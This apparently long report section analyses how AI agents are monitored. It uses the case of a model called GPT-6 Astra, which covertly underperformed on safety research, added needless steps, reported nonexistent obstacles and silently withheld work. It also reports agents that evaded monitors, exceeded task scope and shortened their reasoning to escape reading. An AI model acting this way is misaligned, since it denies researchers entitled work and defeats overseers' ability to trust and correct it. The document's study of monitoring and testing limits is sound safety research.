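Adding readers helps if a good enough reader could recognise the misconduct from a single transcript. But some misconduct shows up only when transcripts are compared, because each one looks ordinary by itself.

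In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI began to complain about GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest flagship model. On safety and alignment research, which aims to keep AI systems under control and behaving as intended, Astra kept adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles, some of which did not exist and others of which it had caused itself. In most of these sessions its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI described the behaviour in a report published on November 4, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes at length.

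The complaints alone proved little, because safety research might just be harder. OpenAI therefore built pairs of coding tasks whose codebases were technically the same, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. It changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. OpenAI scored the work against a rubric, hidden from Astra, that listed what a complete solution should contain.

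Astra completed about 10% of the rubric items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, completed essentially the same share in both cases.

OpenAI then removed certain runs to find out what explained the six-point shortfall. Without the runs in which Astra openly refused, the shortfall was 5 points. Without those in which its reasoning stated a decision to withhold help, it was still 4.7. It dropped to 0.75 only when OpenAI also removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Most of the shortfall therefore came from runs with such doubts. It is less certain that the doubts caused it, since those runs may also have had harder or more alarming tasks.

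These numbers also help explain why a monitor reading one session would struggle. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items, a number invented for illustration. Astra would complete about three of them at 16% and two at 10%. Even a model making its usual effort would leave about 17 undone, so one more missing item is not a sign of misconduct. Across 100 such tasks, the totals would be about 320 and 200, and if the items were independent, a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. But seeing the difference requires having the matching set of tasks for comparison.

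People noticed it because they had a rough comparison. One researcher had used Astra on a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models, which made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model. Outside OpenAI, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, had described something similar in September. Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into videos for MIRI but not into work for a youth arts charity. This is one person's impression of two quite different kinds of work, and would be weak evidence without the experiment.

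OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Safety research often involves alarming material, such as building attacks or training a model to evade monitors. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggests that Astra treats these tasks as dubious but stops short of refusing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, similarly thinks the tasks resemble those that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to produce a refusal. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, to about nine points, which fits this account well.

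Some of the evidence from training points the same way. The gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and widened to six points during it. OpenAI found that one of the graders used in that training had, in certain tests, scored covert underperformance higher than both open refusal and full effort. Training against such a grader could teach a model to underperform covertly, though OpenAI has not established that it did. Researchers also found a training dataset that made a model more likely to invent permission limits. When they subtracted the dataset's effect from Astra's weights, the gap disappeared, but this is an unusual operation, and other experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible.

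A more worrying possibility is that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research. OpenAI searched Astra's reasoning on a large scale and found no evidence of this, or of attempts to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release. But the search was limited because the reasoning in most of the original sessions contained no obvious decision. OpenAI accepts that it can't rule out motives Astra didn't write down.

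A further experiment could better separate the two explanations by including safety tasks that look harmless and capabilities tasks that look dangerous. If caution is the cause, Astra's performance should fall on any task that looks dangerous. If Astra is working against safety research, its performance should also fall on the safety tasks that look harmless.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argues that caution would not excuse a model for secretly withholding help, because an aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. In one example from OpenAI's staff, Astra was asked to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. It left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary. In another, it withheld a fix that might have helped an experiment on evading monitors, and never told the researcher. A researcher who receives such work may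 conclude that a method fails even though nobody has properly tried it.

OpenAI had warned of the weakness before it had the experimental result. In the system card for Astra, the safety document published with the model, it wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch" the model if it tried to "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, without showing it. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted this in September along with Williams's worry that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. After the November report, OpenAI said it was developing new evaluations and monitors for covert underperformance.

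### Harm spread over many steps

Besides comparing sessions, a monitor must sometimes consider how an agent's actions combine. Suppose an agent looks after a company's files for a week. On Monday it copies a customer list into a project folder because a report needs it. On Wednesday it gives everyone in the project access to the folder because a colleague can't open it. On Friday it adds an outside contractor to the project. Each action answers a reasonable request, but the contractor can now read the customer list. A monitor that judged the three actions separately could approve all of them.

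OpenAI faced a similar problem with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Before restoring access, the company added trajectory-level monitoring, which examines the whole sequence of an agent's actions instead of judging each one alone.

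A sequence of actions can provide far more evidence of bad conduct than any single action in it. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a certain kind of slightly odd action is 1.5 times as common in bad runs as in good ones. Seeing it once raises the probability that the run is bad from 0.010% to 0.015%, which is too low to act on. Twenty such actions, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. This raises the probability to roughly 25%, which is high enough that a person should review the run. Real actions are not independent, because one odd choice often leads to the next, so the true gain would be smaller. The evidence still accumulates as long as each action adds some new information.

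Monitors have difficulty keeping a whole sequence of actions in view. OpenAI's investigating agent can read transcripts from all stages of a run, but it starts only after the reviewer, which examines recent activity, has flagged something. If little harm is visible at any one point, the reviewer may flag nothing, and the investigation would not start.

Checking more often shortens delays but doesn't solve this. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for internal Codex traffic and for training runs of its frontier models. At one check every 30 minutes, a day-long run would have 48 checks. If each check had a 0.1% false alarm rate and errors were independent, nearly 5% of harmless day-long runs (1 − 0.999⁴⁸) would raise at least one alert. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for short sessions may therefore be much too high for long ones.

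### What the monitors have caught

Monitors have nonetheless found real misconduct that people had missed. In March 2026, OpenAI said that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as other cases. Agents had disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some had written text meant to make whoever was instructing them do something else. In one case, an automated process asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began to reply with commands for the process to carry out, including one to delete security keys. OpenAI attributed this to confusion. Probably nobody would have read that transcript without an automated monitor.

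The agreement with employees' reports is weaker evidence of high recall than it seems, because employees tend to notice conspicuous failures, which a monitor also finds easily. The comparison is a two-monitor estimate with employees as the second monitor. If they had reported a hypothetical 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all 20, the formula would put the monitor's recall at 100%, even if both had missed subtler cases. With Astra, five months later, employees reported conduct that the monitor had mostly missed.

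OpenAI also said in March that it had not yet detected any real-world sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. That is reassuring about the conspicuous forms of each, but the monitors would have detected no cases of a subtle form they could not recognise, however often it happened.

Once OpenAI knew what to look for, its stored records became much more useful. It searched Astra's reasoning in employees' everyday use of Codex and found these rates:

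| What Astra's sessions contained | Safety and alignment requests | Capabilities requests |
|---|---|---|
| A stated decision to withhold help without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| An explicit refusal | 1.63% | 0.56% |
| An expression of ethical doubt in the reasoning | 7.9% | 2.9% |

At these rates, 10,000 safety requests would produce 25 cases in which the model stated a decision to withhold effort but did not tell the user, and 163 open refusals. OpenAI treats the 0.25% as a possible lower bound, and its experiment supports this. Removing the runs with a stated decision narrowed the gap only from 5 points to 4.7, so a monitor that looked for such statements would have accounted for about 6% of the shortfall left after refusals. The 7.9% is not an upper bound, because a model can do the work badly without expressing a doubt. It can also express a doubt and then do the work properly.

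A drop in flags can mean that a model is behaving better or that the monitor is missing more of its bad conduct. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Suppose Sol had committed 100 bad acts and the monitor had flagged 80. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it committed 50 bad acts and the monitor again flagged 80% of them, or that it committed 100 and the monitor flagged 40%.

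OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI saw this evasion largely in tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. They base this on AISI's tests of frontier models before release.

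Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both OpenAI models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. This makes alert counts even harder to compare between models, because if a monitor catches a smaller share of the new model's misconduct than of its predecessor's, the same number of true alerts would mean that the new model behaves worse.

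## What written reasoning and internal measurements show about why a system acted

A monitor can flag an agent's use of a borrowed password without establishing whether the agent misunderstood its permissions or disregarded them. The third premise of the argument for near-complete visibility is that people can learn which it was from the chain of thought or from measurements inside the model. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects the factors that influenced the model's answer or action.

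### Why hard tasks leave written traces

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it runs a calculation through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it has to produce a token. In the standard design, results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as written tokens. If a hypothetical model can complete 50 dependent steps per token, a problem that requires 400 takes at least eight passes through the stack, and after each of the first seven the model has to write something that lets it continue.

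*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that when a task is hard enough, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, which a monitor can read. This is part of the paper's case for monitoring written reasoning.

Models have also written down much more than they needed to. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI study from March 2025 in which GPT-4o, an older model, read a more capable model's reasoning during training. The more capable model wrote things like "Let's hack" before cheating on programming tasks. In one task that called for a complex function, it identified that the tests checked only for successful completion, so it wrote "return true" instead. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could also read explicit reasoning.

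An agent's written reasoning can reveal whether it knew it was breaking a rule. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation where it attacked software outside the permitted scope of its task. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An investigator who saw only the commands might conclude that Astra had misread the limits. Astra also often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it sometimes took this as approval even when its own reasoning had noted that the reply was probably automated. When AISI made the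 scope more explicit, the attacks became much rarer but did not stop, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

The argument from hard tasks doesn't cover many harmful decisions, because they are easy. An agent may need a lot of reasoning for the rest of its job but very little to decide to use a password it has just found. Even a model that must write down its intermediate results doesn't have to list everything that influenced them. Training usually rewards the final answer, so the model isn't penalised for leaving out a cause. Rewarding better-looking reasoning can make this worse. When OpenAI's researchers penalised the "bad thoughts" in the 2025 study, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept taking the shortcuts.

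### Omission, false justification and reasoning that was never written

Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and the file includes a note that the director prefers supplier A. The model recommends A because of the note. If its reasoning compares the suppliers' prices accurately but leaves out the note, that is an omission. Everything in the text is true, but the manager doesn't learn why the model chose A. If the model writes that it chose A for its faster delivery, when delivery times played no part in the choice, that is a false justification. The model could also recommend A without writing any reasoning.

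These failures call for different checks. The manager can expose the omission by rerunning the task without the note and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the file shows that B delivers faster, the manager can catch the false justification by comparing the reasoning with the file. If A does deliver faster, the manager has to change the delivery times and rerun the task to find out whether they affected the recommendation. If the model wrote no reasoning, investigators have to rely on repeated runs or on measurements from inside the model.

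It is easy to rerun a question about suppliers, but much harder to rerun an agent's day of work on servers that have since changed. The model may also choose differently from one run to the next by chance, so investigators need enough runs with and without the note to separate its effect from ordinary variation.

### The hint experiments of 2025

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers used this kind of comparison to measure how often models leave out of their chain of thought what influenced their answers. They gave two models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They also allowed for changes that would have happened by chance.

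When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer instead of disclosing that they had followed the hint.

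At these rates, silence about a hint is weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint it didn't use. With a mention rate of 25%, the probability that a hint played a part when the reasoning doesn't mention it is

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

If the written reasoning doesn't mention an influence, the reader's estimate of the probability that it affected the model falls only from 50% to 43%, or to 38% using DeepSeek R1's 39% rate of mentioning such influences. A mention would confirm the influence. Written reasoning is therefore much better for confirming that something influenced a model than for ruling it out.

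Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages don't apply to their successors. The task also made omission easy, because a model that is given the answer can use it without writing anything down. A model that has to plan a long series of actions may need to write out its plan.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised a different objection in a July 2026 conference paper, which Exame also describes. They argued that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. Suppose a model correctly calculates that the answer is B, then writes that this may be wrong, recalculates and arrives at C, the answer in the hint. The hint has shaped the text and the answer follows from it, but a researcher who searches for a mention of the hint will count this chain of thought as unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed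 this test were faithful by other measures.

A common way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short, or insert a mistake in it, and see whether the final answer changes. If it does, the written steps helped to produce the answer, but they may not include everything that produced the steps.

The objection matters for monitoring because an attentive reader could notice the model suddenly doubting a correct calculation and investigate, even though the text never mentions a hint. The 25% figure therefore understates how much a monitor could learn from the text. But the model's reasoning still doesn't show why it chose C.

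### Shorter reasoning in newer models

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". When it released Astra in September, it warned that the model showed "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

AISI has measured one reason for the change. In one test that Taylor and colleagues report, models must solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

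The minutes are estimates of a problem's difficulty, not of how long the model took, and skill at mental mathematics may not transfer fully to planning a series of actions. Even so, a nearly sevenfold increase weakens the argument that hard tasks leave written traces. If the same limit applied to other work, Astra would need to write down its reasoning only for problems that take a person more than about 40 minutes to think through, and few decisions to break a rule are that difficult.

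A model that can work without writing out its reasoning does not necessarily do so, but OpenAI has observed Astra writing very little. Financial Express reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote far fewer reasoning tokens when the company told it that its reasoning was being monitored. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings.

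Models have also gained more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI measures this by giving a model a task and an instruction about its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". In March 2026, most models followed the instruction less than 10% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, while trying to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

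AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models in these tests, and it has no figures for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the problem may be largely confined to tasks that require less reasoning.

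In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how written reasoning changed from GPT-5 to Astra. Инк, a Russian business site, reports that OpenAI attributes the reasoning's loss of transparency to the models' growing capability, their design, training methods and efforts to save computing power.

A more capable model can fit more of a problem into each pass through its layers, which can shorten its written reasoning. A model's design can also shorten it. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* explains a design called recurrent depth, in which the model runs several rounds of processing on a query without writing out each step. The model then doesn't need to turn results into text to feed them back into its first layer. Training can have the same effect, for example by rewarding a model for reaching the answer in fewer tokens.

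Cost may be the hardest cause to remove. OpenAI found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which adds up over millions of requests. A developer that chooses it pays more for the same answers and may lose customers to a faster rival. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might reject a small gain in capability if it would make the model's reasoning much harder to read, though it treats this as one consideration among many.

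OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wants "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He was responding to criticism of Astra. TNW (2026) covered that criticism, along with unconfirmed reports that OpenAI had given up some visibility to make the model more capable. TNW notes that people on both sides of the dispute had signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* fourteen months earlier.

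The November study also gives a reason to interpret the trend cautiously, because in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. OpenAI's researchers therefore treat such control as an indirect sign of risk, not as proof that a model deceives anyone.

### The monitor that missed more when it read the reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't always help a monitor catch violations. In an AISI security simulation reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

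Out of every 100 violations, the monitor caught 81 from the actions alone and 49 when it was also given the agent's reasoning. With the reasoning added, it missed at least 32 of the 81 it had caught before, or about 40%. The true share may be higher, because the reasoning could have helped it catch some violations that it had missed from the actions alone.

OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of transcripts or the cause. If both percentages are rounded shares of the same set of transcripts, the set contained at least 37, the smallest number that can produce both 19% (7 of 37) and 51% (19 of 37). Even with only 37 independent transcripts, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. But the transcripts may not have been independent. If most came from a few scenarios in which Astra wrote similar excuses, the result might apply to little beyond those excuses.

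The two percentages also leave out false alarms, so they aren't enough to choose between the two set-ups. Suppose the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags everything above 60. If reading the reasoning lowers every score by 20 points, the monitor will miss more violations but raise fewer false alarms, and lowering the threshold to 40 would undo the change. If reading the reasoning lowers the scores of violations much more than those of harmless runs, the monitor has become worse at telling them apart, and changing the threshold won't fully fix that.

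The monitor may have accepted Astra's excuses. In AISI's earlier simulation Astra wrote that an action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and a monitor that trusted this might let the action pass. How far such text should reassure a monitor depends on how often misbehaving agents write it. Suppose the actions alone make a violation as likely as not, and 95% of harmless runs contain an innocent explanation. If 60% of bad runs contain one too, the explanation should lower the probability of a violation only from 50% to 39%. A monitor that assumes only 10% of bad runs would contain one will lower it to about 10%. (All of these figures are invented.)

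The amount of text may also have mattered, since a suspect command could be hard to spot among thousands of ordinary words in a long chain of thought. Another possible explanation is that the two models are closely related, and models from the same family may accept the same faulty justifications. AISI warns of such shared blind spots.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could cut only the excuses from the reasoning, replace the reasoning with harmless text of the same length, or give the same transcripts to another company's model. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which ruled out the last comparison. AISI says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

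Most of the earlier evidence points the other way. In the March 2025 study, monitors worked best when they could read the complete reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can be "far more effective" than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, and *Monitoring Monitorability* also found an advantage in practical settings. These results can all be correct, because reading the reasoning helps a monitor when an agent writes "Let's hack" but may make it do worse when the agent writes a plausible reason for the same act. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

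Whatever the cause, a developer can take the precaution of having the monitor judge the actions twice, once alone and once with the reasoning, and raise an alert if either reading produces a flag. Under this rule, which would have missed at most 19% of violations on AISI's transcripts, the reasoning can add an alert but never cancel one. The rule requires a second reading, and it gives up the benefit of letting a good explanation in the chain of thought clear an agent that did nothing wrong.

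### What measurements inside the model add

A model computes activations, the numbers it uses to produce each token, whether or not it writes out its reasoning. A developer can record them and look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a topic or an intention. In principle, this method covers omissions and unwritten reasoning as well as the text itself.

Activation probes, which OpenAI uses in the first layer of its monitoring, are the simplest tool. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a probe reads two activations, gives them weights of 2 and −1, and flags any score above 3. It would flag activations of 4 and 1, which score 7, but not activations of 1 and 2, which score 0. Real probes read thousands of activations. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and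 deceptive answers.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the test sets. Running the probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. But a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million sessions, so such a probe is better suited to choosing what another monitor should read than to alerting people directly. The researchers judged that the probes were not yet good enough to serve as a robust defence.

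The choice of labels also limits what a probe can detect. If the training examples contain lies that researchers instructed the model to tell, the probe may learn to recognise obedience to that instruction and miss lies the model tells for other reasons. A high score also shows only that a pattern is present. A model summarising a novel about a fraud may have activations related to deception even though its summary is honest.

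To learn whether a pattern of internal activity influences a model's behavior, researchers have to change the pattern and observe the result. Anthropic researchers did this in March 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin" without writing any intermediate step. Inside the model, they found activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which showed that the answer depended on this unwritten step.

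In the same project, researchers found that the model gave a false account of how it did arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one internal path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A person reading that explanation would have no reason to doubt it. The researchers also gave a Claude model a hard calculation with a suggested answer, and found signs that it had worked backwards from the suggestion to choose steps that led to it. In the hint experiments, researchers could only infer this kind of false justification from changes in the answer.

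Internal evidence can also help uncover motives that a model was trained to conceal. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three found it, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams could examine the training data as well as the model's internals, so the result does not show how much the internal evidence contributed by itself.

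When *Loss of oversight* came out in May 2026, Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's work on monitorability, gave his personal view that researchers can usually find a model's hidden goals if the model is aware of them. They can do this with methods that look inside the model, or by writing the beginning of its answer for it. He also warned that conditions may be easier now than they will be with more capable models. A goal that researchers planted for an exercise is a simpler target than one that nobody intended and that has no agreed name. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

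If models did more of their reasoning internally, researchers would need these measurements more but find them harder to check. When a model writes out its steps, researchers can compare the text with what they find inside the model. With recurrent depth, they can still record the activations, but they have no written steps that could reveal a misinterpretation, so they have to rely on experiments like the one with Texas and California.

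The Anthropic researchers also reported that their 2025 tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a fraction of what the model had computed. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. Later tools may be faster, but investigators of an incident as large as the Hugging Face break-in would still first have to choose a few moments to examine, relying mostly on the recorded actions and written reasoning.

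## What a finite number of tests can establish

The fourth premise of the argument for near-complete visibility is that evaluation suites test enough situations. The number needed depends on how rare a failure the developer needs to rule out. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in use. But even a model that behaves the same way in the same situation could pass every test and still fail in use, and a short calculation shows how often this could happen.

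### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all sessions, and testers pick n sessions at random. The chance that every one of them goes well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

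p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all of n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the model would pass every test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the testers knew about the model beforehand.

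With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the model handles 10 million sessions a day (an invented figure), a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests. A single failure among n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

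Tests of this size are good at finding common faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 responses, so a random sample of 3,000 responses would contain about ten examples. It produced forbidden extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000, so a sample that size would have an 87% chance of containing none.

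The rule applies only to independent tests. If testers produce 3,000 tests by rewording 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the rewordings of a scenario always pass or fail together, they have only 30 independent tests and a limit of about 10%. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure, and the limit doubles if the grader misses half of them.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a test once and fail it later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When the models gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of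 them and Qwen to 64%. A test with one answer per request would have scored the two models as equal and missed most of the requests that could draw a harmful answer.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build computers for aircraft met this problem decades ago. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, recalled that they worked on it after seeing requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours.

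By the rule of three, testers would have to run a system for three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once per billion hours on average. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or about 342 years on 1,000 computers running side by side.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish reliability at this level. One of two possible workarounds they examined was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the pace at which testers find and fix faults, but these would also need excessive testing.

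The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails in one hour out of 10,000 (an invented rate). If their failures are independent, at least two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But engineers would need evidence of that independence, and measuring such a rare joint failure takes as long as testing a single, equally reliable program. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

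Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers know nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, they would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

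They also considered other kinds of evidence: experience with similar programs, the quality of the development process, redundancy, and mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Each could justify a somewhat stronger claim than testing alone, but none could support a claim of a billion hours. Experience with earlier programs is weak evidence about a new design, for example, and a correct proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

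*Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, by the NASA engineers Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), recommended techniques that engineers can describe completely in mathematics over more powerful or flexible ones that they can assess only by simulation and testing. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, also of NASA, added that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start, with few interacting parts. A large language model is close to the opposite of what these papers recommended. It consists of billions of learned numbers, and no one has written a full specification of correct behaviour to check them against.

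AI developers can, however, run many copies of a model at once. A million agents working in parallel would complete three billion hours in 125 days. At an assumed $1 per agent-hour, the test would cost $3 billion, and the developer might have replaced the model before it ended. In its December 3, 2026 article on measuring alignment, OpenAI accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

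Few uses of AI need failure rates as low as those required of aircraft. A developer may tolerate one invented fact in a thousand answers, and ordinary testing can check whether a system meets that rate. The limits of testing matter most for failures that would be serious even once, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, because developers need such failures to be very rare.

### Two programs that pass the same tests

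Two hypothetical programs approve or reject payments to eight-digit account numbers. Program A approves only the accounts on a list. Program B approves those accounts and also account 73204118, which is not on the list. A tester tries one million of the 100 million possible numbers, chosen at random. There is a 99% chance that 73204118 is not among them, in which case A and B produce identical results and no analysis of those results can tell the programs apart.

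The rule of three still gives a correct upper limit on the failure rate of both programs, since B fails on only one number in 100 million. But that rate applies to numbers chosen at random, and a thief who knows about the exception can use it every time.

Anyone who read B's code would quickly spot the extra account. A language model has no such line of code to read, and researchers can so far explain only part of what it computes, even with tools for looking inside it. Testers also cannot try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

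In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never approves an unlisted account". He proved that for any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether the program has it. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can know what a program will do, but it does not rule out proving that a particular program has such a property.

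The proof shows that such a procedure would solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property about unlisted accounts. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, approves unlisted account 73204118. The new program is safe only if P runs forever, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

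Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular one. A programmer can prove in a few lines that Program A never approves an unlisted account. Verification tools do this for larger programs by accepting only certain kinds of code, or by sometimes returning "don't know". A language model with a fixed limit on its input and output always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, so somebody could in principle check them all, but there are too many to do so in practice. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write and run any program with unlimited storage, but even then it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular agent.

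### Whether the tests resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their tests from the operational profile, which describes the situations a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, made operational profiles a standard part of software testing in the 1990s.

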